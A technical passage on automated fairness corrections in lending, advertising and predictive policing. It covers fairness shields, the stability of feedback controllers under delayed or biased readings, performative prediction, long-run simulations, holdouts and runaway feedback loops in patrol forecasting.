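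The shield finds the cheapest policy by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end. A finished run has a future cost of zero if its gap is within the limit and infinity if it is not. For any earlier point, the calculation is

expected cost = sum over possible next cases of [probability of the case × the smaller of (cost if kept) and (cost if reversed + *c*)],

where *c* is the price of reversing that recommendation.

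A small example shows how this works. Take a limit of 10 points at the 100th decision. After 98 decisions, the lender has approved 29 of 49 applicants in group A and 24 of 49 in group B, a gap of 10.2 points. Each of the last two applicants is equally likely to come from either group and to have either recommendation, and each reversal costs 1. The expected costs for the 99th applicant are then:

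| Group and recommendation | If the shield keeps it | If the shield reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| A, approve | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, reject | 0 | 1.5 |
| B, approve | 0.25 | infinite |
| B, reject | infinite | 1.25 |

In the last row the shield must approve an applicant whom the model would reject. If it didn't, and the 100th applicant also came from group B, the gap would be 10.2 points even if that applicant were approved. In the first row the shield lets the approval stand, although this widens the gap for now. Reversing it would mean one certain reversal, while waiting leaves an even chance of having to reverse the final recommendation, so the expected number of reversals is only 0.5.

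The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions, but the gap depends only on four counts, the applicants and approvals in each group. The program therefore needs only one entry per combination. For 100 decisions, Cano and colleagues computed a demographic-parity shield in about a second with 30 megabytes of memory. The number of entries still grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of decisions, so 1,000 decisions would need about 10,000 times as many entries as 100.

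The operator has to supply the probabilities of the possible next cases. Wrong probabilities can raise the shield's cost above what is necessary, but they don't weaken the guarantee as long as they don't rule out a case that can occur. This is because the infinite costs depend on which cases are possible, however unlikely they are. In their experiments, Cano and colleagues used each group's share of the population and assumed that the model would approve and reject equally often.

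The correction accounts for the merits of a case only through the penalty for reversing its decision. A lender could set a high penalty for overriding a confident prediction and a low one for a borderline case. Cano and colleagues applied the same penalty to every reversal, which minimises the number of changed decisions but treats an application that narrowly failed the same as one that fell far short.

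Tests of shields replayed four standard datasets, including the COMPAS records and a set of German credit applications. Without a shield, the models exceeded the limit at the end of 44% of runs for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity; with a shield, they never did. At a limit of 10 points, the average loss of accuracy was below 9% in every demographic-parity test, but for equal opportunity it exceeded 50% on the German data. A shield can always comply, since approving everyone or rejecting everyone gives a gap of zero, and an unlucky order of applicants can push it towards those extremes.

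For equal opportunity, the shield also has to learn after each decision whether the person merited approval, and a lender cannot learn this about people it rejects. The method also assumes that the shield's decisions don't change the mix of applicants and recommendations, so the guarantee of lowest cost doesn't extend to a data loop. Cano and colleagues wrote in a 2025 survey of the field that they knew of no work on enforcing fairness in systems whose approval rates change over time, though they outlined how shields might be extended if the pattern of change is known.

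#### What happens after the last decision

The guarantee holds at the chosen end point, so a lender that keeps operating needs a new shield for the next block of decisions. Restarting the same one can fail badly. An example adapted from Cano and colleagues has two blocks of 100 decisions:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 8.9 points |
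| Second block | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 8.9 points |
| Both together | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 points |

Each block meets a 10-point limit, but the combined gap is 80 points because most of group A applied when approvals were common and most of group B applied when they were rare. If both groups apply in equal numbers in every block, the combined gap stays within the limit. In simulations with ten blocks of 50 decisions, restarted shields kept the combined gap within the limit in about 96% of demographic-parity cases.

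The alternative is to recompute the shield for each block, taking earlier decisions into account. This kept the gap within the limit in all the cases tested, partly by letting a later gap in one group's favour offset an earlier gap in the other's. In Cano Córdoba's example, a company with a 20-point limit accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B in its first 1,000 decisions. The recomputed shield would allow rates of 50% and 72% in the next 1,000. The combined rates look balanced, but group B applicants rejected in the first round gain nothing, and group A applicants in the second face a 22-point gap.

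### Energy shields

A conventional shield may do nothing for a long time and then take over completely when the gap reaches its limit. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) introduces a shield that acts more gradually. When a decision would push the running average further from a chosen pivot, the shield reverses it with a probability that increases with the distance from the pivot. The same method works for the gap between two groups.

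Their simplest example is a website that shows advertisements from two companies with equal bids, so each should get about half the space. One of the curves they tested sets the probability of a reversal at 4 × (share − 0.5)². If company A has had 60% of the advertisements so far, there is a 4% chance that the shield replaces its next one. This chance rises to 16% at a 70% share and 64% at a 90% share.

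A weak correction may not reach the target. Suppose the website's own algorithm picks company A 65% of the time. With the curve above, company A's share settles at 61.5%, where the shield reverses just enough selections to hold the share steady. That is outside a permitted range of 40% to 60%, even though the pivot is exactly 50%. For the share to settle at 50%, the shield must still reverse 23% of company A's selections, or 15% of all decisions, when the share is at 50%. The operator therefore has to place the pivot beyond the target, and Cano and colleagues provide a procedure that searches for the least intrusive curve that works.

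They prove two kinds of guarantee. In the long run, the average converges to the target if the curve has the right height at the target. In the short run, the chance of being outside the permitted range falls exponentially with the number of decisions. The general formula limiting this chance is loose. For a target of 50% and a permitted range of 40% to 60%, it gives no useful limit after 1,000 decisions and a limit of about 9% after 10,000. The search procedure therefore calculates the earlier probabilities exactly.

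Both guarantees assume that the underlying decision rate stays fixed. The long-run result still holds if the shield has to estimate that rate, but it weakens if the rate keeps changing, as it would for a lender that retrains its model every month. In that case, no shield that leaves the algorithm some influence can guarantee convergence to a single point. For the curve above, it can guarantee only that the long-run share stays between 25% and 75%.

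Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with the two earlier types on census, COMPAS and German credit data. These are the averages after 500 people:

| Shield | Final gap | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Conventional, restarted for each block | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Conventional, recomputed for each block | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

Energy shields ended with smaller gaps than the conventional shields, but the conventional shields had only a single limit of 15 points, while the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5. The recomputed shield met its limit with about a quarter as many reversals as the energy shield. In one test on the German data, the energy shield missed its stricter target, ending with a gap of 9.5 points after reversing fewer than one decision on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees the target only in the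 long run.

The random element could be awkward in lending, because two identical applicants may get different answers by chance. It matters less for advertisements or recommendations, where the same person receives many decisions. For recommender systems, De Pasquale and colleagues similarly prefer to balance fairness over time instead of imposing it on every recommendation.

### When a correction settles

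Whatever the controller adjusts, its operator has to decide how strongly it should react. The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations and don't describe any real lender. Let *g* be the current gap, and let the controller remove *K* times the gap in each period. With an up-to-date reading, and without the data loop in the first section's formula,

next gap = *g* − *K* × *g* = (1 − *K*) × *g*.

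After *n* periods, the gap is (1 − *K*)ⁿ times its original value. It shrinks towards zero only if 1 − *K* lies between −1 and 1, so *K* must be between 0 and 2. If *K* is below 1, the gap closes steadily and the same group stays ahead. If *K* is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots and the advantage alternates between the groups, but each swing is smaller than the last.

*K* depends on how the approval rate responds to the threshold as well as on the controller's settings, so the operator doesn't set it directly. The controller in the first section lowers group B's threshold by 0.002 for each point of gap. If lowering the threshold by 0.01 raises the group's approval rate by 3 points, *K* is 0.6 and the gap closes smoothly. If many applicants have scores just below the cut-off, the same change might raise the rate by 12 points. *K* would then be 2.4 and the system would be unstable,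 even with the same controller settings. An operator should therefore measure how the approval rate responds to a small change in the threshold, and measure it again when the applicants or the model change.

The same thing happens in advertising. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) describes a controller at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that raises or lowers bids so that an advertiser's budget lasts the day. Like a fairness correction, the controller measures a deviation and corrects it. For small budgets aimed at large audiences, a minor change in the bid changes spending disproportionately, so a setting that works for other campaigns may be too strong.

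### What an old reading does

If the reading is one period old, the controller subtracts *K* times the previous gap:

gapₜ₊₁ = gapₜ − *K* × gapₜ₋₁.

To find out when this settles, we can look for solutions in which the gap is multiplied by the same number *r* in every period. These require *r*² − *r* + *K* = 0. For *K* between 0 and ¼, both values of *r* are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the gap fades without oscillating. Above ¼, they are complex numbers of size √*K*, so the gap oscillates and the swings change by a factor of √*K* per period. The swings die away only if *K* is below 1. One period of delay therefore halves the safe range of *K*, from 0–2 to 0–1.

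The table follows a gap of 10 points. A negative number is a gap in favour of group B.

| Period | Current reading, *K* = 1.2 | Reading one period old, *K* = 1.2 | Reading one period old, *K* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 1.1 |

In the middle column, the controller first subtracts 12 points, which leaves a gap of −2 points, in favour of group B. Its next reading still shows the old gap of 10, so it subtracts another 12. By the time it receives the reading of −2, the true gap is −14. Each correction is the right response to the reading on the dashboard, but after six periods the gap is almost twice its original size.

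Longer delays shrink the safe range further. When a reading is *d* periods old, the upper limit on *K* is 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)), with the angle in radians. For a delay of two periods, the limit is 0.62. A lender that adjusts its threshold every month based on repayments of two-year loans has a delay of 24 periods. Its limit is 0.064, so it can safely remove no more than about 6% of the measured gap each month.

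Live tests at Snap produced the same pattern. When Apparaju and colleagues replaced the company's budget controller with a more reactive one, spending kept surging and stalling, and its average deviation from the plan was 88% larger than with the old controller. They then averaged the last 20 readings to reduce the swings, but this meant the controller was acting on older data, and the deviation rose to 173% above the old controller's. A version with smaller steps cut the deviation by 13% and made bid adjustments 54% less variable, but could take nearly half a day to settle. *Ctrl-A* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a controller that adjusts a model's training data during training. With a low gain, the controller approached a new target slowly, and with a high gain it oscillated strongly.

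### Why faster correction does not help

If an operator corrects a persistent gap more often but the readings are just as old, each correction has to be smaller. With readings that are eight weeks old, a controller that acts every four weeks has a delay of two periods and a limit of 0.62. If it acts every week, the delay is eight periods and the limit falls to 0.18. Four weekly corrections at that limit add up to 0.74, not much more than a single correction of 0.62. To correct substantially faster, the operator needs fresher readings.

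Noise is a second reason for restraint. With 400 applicants per group in each period, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, as in the previous section, and a controller that reacts to these errors creates real differences between the groups. If each reading is current and uses new applicants, the typical size of these differences is the standard error multiplied by √(*K* / (2 − *K*)), which is 1.2 points for *K* = 0.2, 3.5 points for *K* = 1 and 6.1 points for *K* = 1.5. Weekly readings from a quarter as many applicants would have twice the standard error.

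The gain can also be too low. As the first section showed, it has to exceed the rate at which the data loop widens the gap. Steady outside pressure sets another lower bound. If something adds 1 point to the gap every period, the gap settles at 1/*K* points, which is 5 points for *K* = 0.2 and 2 points for *K* = 0.5. A reasonable approach is to start well below the stability limit and raise the gain only if the gap stays too large without oscillating. The controller can also ignore small deviations and take larger steps only for large ones, as Snap's does. With delayed readings, the large steps still have to stay within the stability limit.

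### When the monitor is biased

No gain can correct an error in the monitor itself. Suppose the monitor reads the gap 5 points too low, perhaps because its group labels are wrong in a way that relates to the outcome. The controller then acts on *g* − 5:

next gap = *g* − *K* × (*g* − 5).

The correction stops when the reading is zero, which happens when the true gap is 5 points. With *K* = 0.5 and a true gap of 15 points, the next three corrections reduce the gap to 10, 7.5 and 6.25, while the dashboard shows 5, 2.5 and 1.25. A higher gain within the stable range only brings the system to that 5-point gap sooner. If the true gap starts at 2 points, the dashboard shows −3 and the controller widens the gap until it reaches 5.

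As the previous section showed, a monitor that underestimates every gap by the same percentage weakens the correction, but a reading of zero still means a true gap of zero. If the monitor is instead off by a fixed amount, a true gap of that size remains when the reading reaches zero. The controller's log would not reveal this, because the recorded gap shrinks smoothly to zero, just as it would if the correction had worked. To detect the error, the operator needs a measurement from outside the monitor, such as a sample of people who report their own group membership.

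## Testing the long-run effect of a correction

The usual way to test a correction is to replay it on stored records. The lender applies the new threshold for group B to last year's applications and computes the gap it would have produced. Cano and colleagues tested their shields this way. A replay shows how a correction treats the applicants in the file, but it cannot reveal a data loop, because stored data do not change in response to new decisions. If the new threshold would have approved someone who then defaulted, the next month's records don't include the resulting drop in that person's credit score.

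Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes two problems with test data for lending. The data record repayment only for people who received loans, and the lender's thresholds change the credit scores it will later use to judge the same people. More records of the same kind would fix neither problem. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, add that a stored credit dataset is a snapshot taken under one fixed acceptance rule, so it contains no evidence of how applicants react when the rule changes.

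In one example from the first section, the controller removed 10% of the gap each round while the data loop added 20%, so the gap grew. If tested on a stored file, the same controller would appear to shrink the gap by 10% a round.

### When retraining settles

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict, as when a lender charges a high interest rate because it predicts default, and the rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model on data that the previous model helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that result from its own use, so retraining returns the same model.

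Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the training error curves upwards around the best fit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data or the model change.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If β/γ is 4 and ε is 0.1, the factor is 0.4, and five rounds remove about 99% of the distance. If ε is 0.3, the factor is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer holds. Retraining may still converge, but they constructed cases beyond the limit in which it never does.

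The operator chooses the error function and can study γ and β before launch. But the sensitivity depends on how people respond to the model, which stored data don't capture. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, the proof permits only half as much sensitivity, and the number of records it requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

Thresholds can violate the condition. In the earlier hospital example, suppose staff arrange follow-up care for a type of patient whenever the predicted risk of readmission reaches 50%, and the care always works. The patients stay well, so the retrained model predicts a low risk and the hospital stops the care. Readmissions return, the next model predicts a high risk, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such abrupt changes are common wherever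 decision-makers apply a threshold to a prediction. They matter less when scores are widely spread, because a small change in the model moves only a few people across the threshold.

### Why a stable model need be neither fair nor best

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable model and the best one, and their example can be adapted to lending. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay if the lender predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. Higher predictions bring better loan terms, so each 10-point increase in a group's prediction raises its repayment rate by 2 points.

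A lender that trains on the first results predicts 60% and 40%, which moves actual repayment to 62% and 38%. The next model predicts those figures and moves repayment to 62.4% and 37.6%. Retraining settles in the second row of the table:

| Model | Predicted repayment (A, B) | Actual repayment (A, B) | Difference in actual repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 20 points | 0.250 |
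| Performatively stable | 62.5%, 37.5% | 62.5%, 37.5% | 25 points | 0.234 |
| Lowest error | 66.7%, 33.3% | 63.3%, 36.7% | 26.7 points | 0.233 |

The stable model would pass a calibration check because its predictions are exactly right, even though the lender has widened the difference in repayment by 5 points. However, it is not the most accurate model. A lender can reduce prediction error slightly by exaggerating the difference, because outcomes closer to 0% or 100% are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the error function, the stable and most accurate models are close to each other when the feedback is weak. Their result concerns prediction error and does not guarantee fairness.

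Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, found that a stable model can have much larger errors for one group than for another. Common fairness corrections can help, but may also fail and stop the retraining from settling. By contrast, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, argue that an operator can avoid the conflict between fairness metrics by influencing people. That conflict arises from unequal base rates, which a well-chosen policy might bring together.

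Two further assumptions limit how far the convergence theorem applies to lending. The first is that the operator sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, when a fixed threshold determines whose outcomes the operator sees, models trained on those outcomes can end up arbitrarily far from models trained on everyone's. The second is that deploying a given model always produces the same data. Credit histories violate this because an applicant's score today depends on earlier models' decisions.

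### Simulating many rounds

A long-run simulation can include that history. The analyst writes rules for how people respond to decisions, creates an artificial population and lets the system make decisions about it. After each round the rules update the population, and the system decides again.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google used this method in *Fairness is not Static* (2020). They extended a model by Liu and colleagues, which covered only one round of lending. In the simulation, repayments and defaults change borrowers' credit scores, and group 2 starts with lower scores than group 1. One lender maximises its profit. The other also maximises profit but must satisfy equal opportunity, so it sometimes sets a lower threshold for group 2 than the first lender does.

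Srinivasan, one of the co-authors, reports that the long-run results partly agreed with the one-step result. The equal-opportunity lender made too many loans that group 2 could not repay, and the difference in credit scores ended up wider than under the profit-maximising lender. But group 2 also received significantly more loans, a benefit that a one-step test of scores would have missed. Whether the correction helped depends on whether the operator judges welfare by credit scores or by access to credit.

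The simulation also showed that equal opportunity in every round does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of good borrowers in both groups in a bad year and 90% in a good year. If 300 of group A's 400 good borrowers apply in the good year, but only 100 of group B's 400 do, the two-year approval rates are 80% for group A and 60% for group B, though a monitor that resets every year would report no gap.

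#### When people stop applying

Palit and colleagues also let the number of applicants change in response to earlier lending decisions. Their simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics based on US census records. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth, and people apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received approvals.

A simulated lender that penalised gaps in equal opportunity between men and women soon met its target, with approval rates differing by about one percentage point. The penalty then stopped affecting its decisions. Men had started out wealthier and applied more, and over the whole run they received four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women who received a loan in each episode peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. The final difference in average wealth was 1,087 units, only slightly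 smaller than the 1,181 under a lender that ignored fairness.

When the lender penalised the difference in wealth itself, that difference fell to 47 units, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. This worked only with a learning method that anticipated how applicants would respond. With an ordinary method and the same target, the average difference was 745 units, results varied greatly between runs, and profit fell by more than 90%. An operator who replaces an approval metric with an outcome metric therefore needs to change the controller too.

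Part of the result follows from the simulation's assumption that wealthier groups apply more. The two simulators also gave different results for the profit-maximising lender, which did less harm than the equal-opportunity lender in D'Amour's simulation and about as much in Eutopia. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* quotes a 2020 study that found the same fairness constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. Easier approval may help people get ahead, or it may weaken their motivation to become better qualified.

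The length of the simulation can also reverse the result. *Policy Design in Long-run Welfare Dynamics* (2025) compared a policy that always helps the worst-off person with one that helps whoever would gain most at that moment. Under the model's assumptions, the first policy does worse in the short run but better in the long run.

### FairSense: finding the settings that matter

Nobody knows the true rules, so an analyst can run the simulation under many plausible ones. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this before a system goes live. The developer supplies the possible system designs, a fairness metric, a dataset representing the population and a model of how decisions change that population. Anything uncertain becomes a setting with several possible values. In the lending study, for example, repayment could raise a credit score by 8 to 20 points and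 default could lower it by 16 to 40.

For each combination of settings, FairSense simulates the system and its environment together. The system makes decisions about a sample of people, the environment changes in response, with some randomness, and the system decides again. The tool repeats the run until the average result is precise enough. It scores each run by how far the average or highest gap rises above the starting value.

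A regression then relates these scores to the settings and to every pair of settings. It shows how much of the variation each one explains:

| Case study | Combinations | Change from first to last step, on average | Most influential setting | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 768 | Racial gap in approval rates rose by 3.2 points | Whether the lender maximises profit or also enforces equal opportunity | 77% |
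| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap in scores between men and women rose from 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Relative difference between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of incidents discovered outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

In the opioid study, doctors use the scores to decide what to prescribe. The choice of model mattered far more in the simulation than the score at which a doctor should cut a prescription. A lender could test its controller the same way, by varying the gain, the age of the readings and the strength of the data loop. If the strength of the loop mattered most, measuring it would be more useful than further tuning.

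Simulating every combination can take a long time. In the policing study, it took about 119 hours. FairSense can instead simulate a small set of combinations that includes every possible pair of values. In the lending study, this cut the number of combinations from 768 to 33 and the time from 2.3 hours to six minutes, and the ranking of the most influential settings was similar.

In the lending study, the profit-maximising rule scored better on long-run fairness than the equal-opportunity rule. This result calls for caution because the study judged an equal-opportunity correction by demographic parity, a different fairness criterion. The score also measures only the increase in the gap, so a system that starts with a large gap and keeps it gets a perfect score. An operator should therefore check the final gap too.

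She and colleagues did not check their simulations against real deployments. They point out that the lending and policing results agree with earlier models, but this is weak evidence because they built the simulated environments from the same line of research. They suggest comparing the simulation with live observations after launch and updating the simulation when the two diverge. *MAFE* (2025) notes another limitation: most work on long-term fairness assumes a single decision-maker, though a borrower whom one lender rejects may get a loan from another.

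### Holdouts

Tests on the running system can replace a simulation's assumptions with measurements, but they affect real people. Palit and colleagues consider it unethical and incompatible with fair-lending rules to deploy a policy that is expected to fail. The case is different when an operator expects a correction to help and needs to know whether it does.

In a holdout, the system leaves a randomly chosen share of cases uncorrected. The operator compares the gap among these cases with the gap among the rest. Changes in the economy or the mix of applicants affect both sets of cases, so a lasting difference between the two gaps is evidence of the correction's effect.

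An ordinary holdout can still miss a data loop. If the lender assigns individual applicants at random but retrains one model on everyone's records, the correction also changes the model that scores the holdout. To measure the loop, the lender has to assign whole branches or regions to a corrected or an uncorrected group, train a separate model on each group's data, and keep people in the same group long enough for loans to fall due. The resulting estimate is less precise, because twenty branches provide only twenty units to compare, however many applicants they have.

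Even the simpler version is slow. Suppose 100 people from each group apply every week, and the uncorrected system approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. A 5% holdout contains 260 applicants per group after a year. The difference between the approval gap in the holdout and the gap under the corrected system then has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A 20% holdout reduces it to about 5 points.

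A holdout raises an ethical problem because it withholds the correction from some of the people it was meant to help. If a full correction would give group B the same approval rate as group A, the 5% holdout denies loans to about 39 people in group B over the year, and the 20% holdout to about 156. But if the correction does harm, the holdout spares people from it. When the operator is confident of the benefit, it can introduce the correction branch by branch in random order. Everyone eventually receives it, but the comparison ends once the last branch has joined.

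### Occasional random decisions

A holdout doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender can approve a small random share of the people it would normally reject, which researchers call exploration. Every rejected applicant has the same known chance of selection, so the results represent the whole rejected group.

Suppose the lender rejects 2,860 people from group B in a year, then approves a random 5% of them, which is 143 people. About 47 repay and 96 default. Each of the 143 stands for 20 rejected applicants, so the lender estimates that it would have missed about 940 good borrowers without the test. Its normal rule approved 2,184 good borrowers in group B, which puts the group's equal-opportunity rate at about 70%, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way.

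These outcomes can also reduce the training problem described in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. The paper's retraining method gets closer to the true stable model as more outcomes become available.

The lender loses money on the 96 defaults, and the borrowers who default end up with lower credit scores. The lender could keep the random loans small. It could also exclude applicants with very low estimates, but then it would learn nothing about them. In a bail system, the equivalent test would release defendants whom the model classifies as dangerous, which would put other people at risk. Random decisions are easier to defend when a mistake does little harm and can be reversed.

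### A measure the system cannot influence

Neither test corrects a faulty monitor, because the monitor will mislabel people in the holdout too. The operator needs a measurement from a source that the system's decisions don't affect.

For group labels, that source can be the sample of self-reported race recommended earlier. The operator should compute the gap twice for the same people, once with the monitor's labels and once with the race they reported. Chance differences in who was approved affect both figures, so this comparison is usually more precise than one between separate samples. To check for departures from the applicant pool, the operator can compare the number of applicants from each group with census figures for the area. Credit scores are a poor independent measure because the lender's own decisions change them.

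Such a measure is expensive and slow, and the people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. It also requires the operator to hold sensitive data, which creates a risk for the people it describes even if the monitor is accurate. The operator must also keep the measure out of the controller, because it is no longer an independent check once the controller starts correcting towards it.

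The table lists signs an operator can look for. It omits a falling gap on the dashboard because that can occur under any of the three conditions.

| Sign | Stabilising correction | Runaway loop | Biased monitor | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction needed to hold the gap steady | Levels off or shrinks | Keeps growing | Usually levels off | Record of corrections, compared with a holdout |
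| Applications from the disadvantaged group | Steady or rising | Often falling | No typical pattern | Comparison with census figures |
| True gap in corrected branches | Smaller than in holdout branches | Keeps widening, and may exceed the holdout's | May be no smaller than in the holdout, although the dashboard shows an improvement | Holdout by branch, with separate models and self-reported groups |
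| Equal-opportunity gap, including rejected applicants | Small and steady | Widens over time | Differs from the dashboard | Random approvals |
| Gap by self-reported group | Close to the dashboard figure | Grows over time | Stays away from zero when the dashboard shows zero | Survey of a random sample |

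## Policing: when patrols produce the data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime will happen next, and police send patrols to those places. The officers then find offences that nobody would have reported, and police add them to the records used for the next forecast. How much this feedback loop distorts the forecasts depends on what share of the records comes from patrols rather than from the public.

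### The Oakland simulation

To tell whether forecasts follow crime or only past policing, researchers need an estimate of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining an artificial population matching the city's demographics with a national health survey on drug use. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

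Lum and Isaac then applied a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, to the police's drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm, adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, gives each place a background rate of crime and temporarily raises the forecast there after every recorded crime. If police had followed its forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

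That result shows the algorithm reproducing a bias in its data, but it involves no feedback because the records were fixed. To add feedback through the data, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The forecasts then concentrated increasingly on the places already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

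Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and uses crime reports instead of arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland records were also crime reports and included incidents without an arrest. She and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison. The objection about drug crime still matters because the feedback loop depends on patrols adding records, and patrols add far fewer for burglary than for drug possession.

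### How a small difference can attract every patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to two areas and one officer. In its model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, labelled A or B after the area where it happened. Every day the police draw a ball, send the officer to that area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball with the same label.

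Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, and that these are the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive patrols in proportion to its crime, so A's correct share is 10/21, or 47.6%. If *x* is the share of patrols that go to A, then

A's share of new records = 0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)).

With patrols split evenly, A supplies 47.6% of the new records, so its share of the urn starts to fall. It keeps falling past the correct value because the officer now visits A less often. When A receives 47.6% of patrols, it supplies only 45.2% of new records. The share can settle only where the new records have the same mix as the old ones, which happens at 0% and 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that all patrols are certain to go to B in the long run.

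Even if the two crime rates are equal, the police don't learn that the areas are the same. The share settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's long-run share averages 60%.

The theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens. In the 10% and 11% example, the number of balls for B grows roughly as the 1.1th power of the number for A. Starting from 100 records in each area, and ignoring chance, B's share would reach 55% at about 1,650 records in total, which would take almost 40 years with one patrol a day. A 90% share would require more than three trillion records.

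A system that discards old records can change much faster. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The first area's correct share of patrols was 56.7%, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

### Adding reports from the public

Most police records also include incidents that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Let *w* be the weight of discovered incidents, 1 − *w* the weight of reported ones, and *a* and *b* the true crime rates. If both kinds of record reflect those rates, A's share settles where

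*x* = [(1 − *w*)*a* + *wax*] / [(1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*) + *wax* + *wb*(1 − *x*)].

The numerator is the weight of new records from A, and the denominator is the weight from both areas. With *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.11 and equal weights, this simplifies to 0.005*x*² − 0.11*x* + 0.05 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 46.4%. Other weights and crime rates give the following shares:

| Weight of discovered incidents | A's share, with crime rates of 10% and 11% | A's share, with crime rates of 10% and 20% |
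|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 6% | 47.5% | 32.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Reports from the public therefore prevent a complete runaway feedback loop, but they don't remove the distortion. The distortion is larger when the areas differ more, which Ensign and colleagues point out is when a forecast is most useful.

The 6% row is probably closest to ordinary crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. At 6%, the feedback loop hardly matters. It could matter a great deal for drug possession, which has no victim to report it. The result of the FairSense policing simulation also depended mainly on how many incidents became known outside the predicted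 hotspots.

### An automatic correction and its assumptions

Ensign and colleagues proposed filtering discovered incidents before the algorithm learns from them. If police go to area A 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. More generally, the chance that an incident from A enters the records is

(chance of a patrol in A) × (chance of a discovery) × (chance of keeping it) = *x* × *a* × (1 − *x*).

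For B it is (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x*. The patrol shares cancel when the two are compared, so the new records reflect only the crime rates *a* and *b*. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to enter the sample. The system keeps every incident that the public reports. Reports from the area the officer visited keep their usual weight, because that area also supplies discovered incidents, while reports from the other area count in full.

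The filter works on the inputs, so a police force could add it without changing the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the correct shares. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

This is not quite automated bias correction as defined in the first section, because it never measures a gap between protected groups. It aims to match patrols to crime, which may leave one group with many more patrols than another. It also rests on several assumptions:

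- **Patrols follow the stated probabilities.** If officers ignore the forecast, the system discards the wrong share of incidents.
- **Every area has some chance of a patrol.** With a 90/10 split and equal crime rates, the filter keeps 18% of discovered incidents. With a 99/1 split it keeps 2%, and if one area receives no patrols it keeps nothing, so the system cannot recover.
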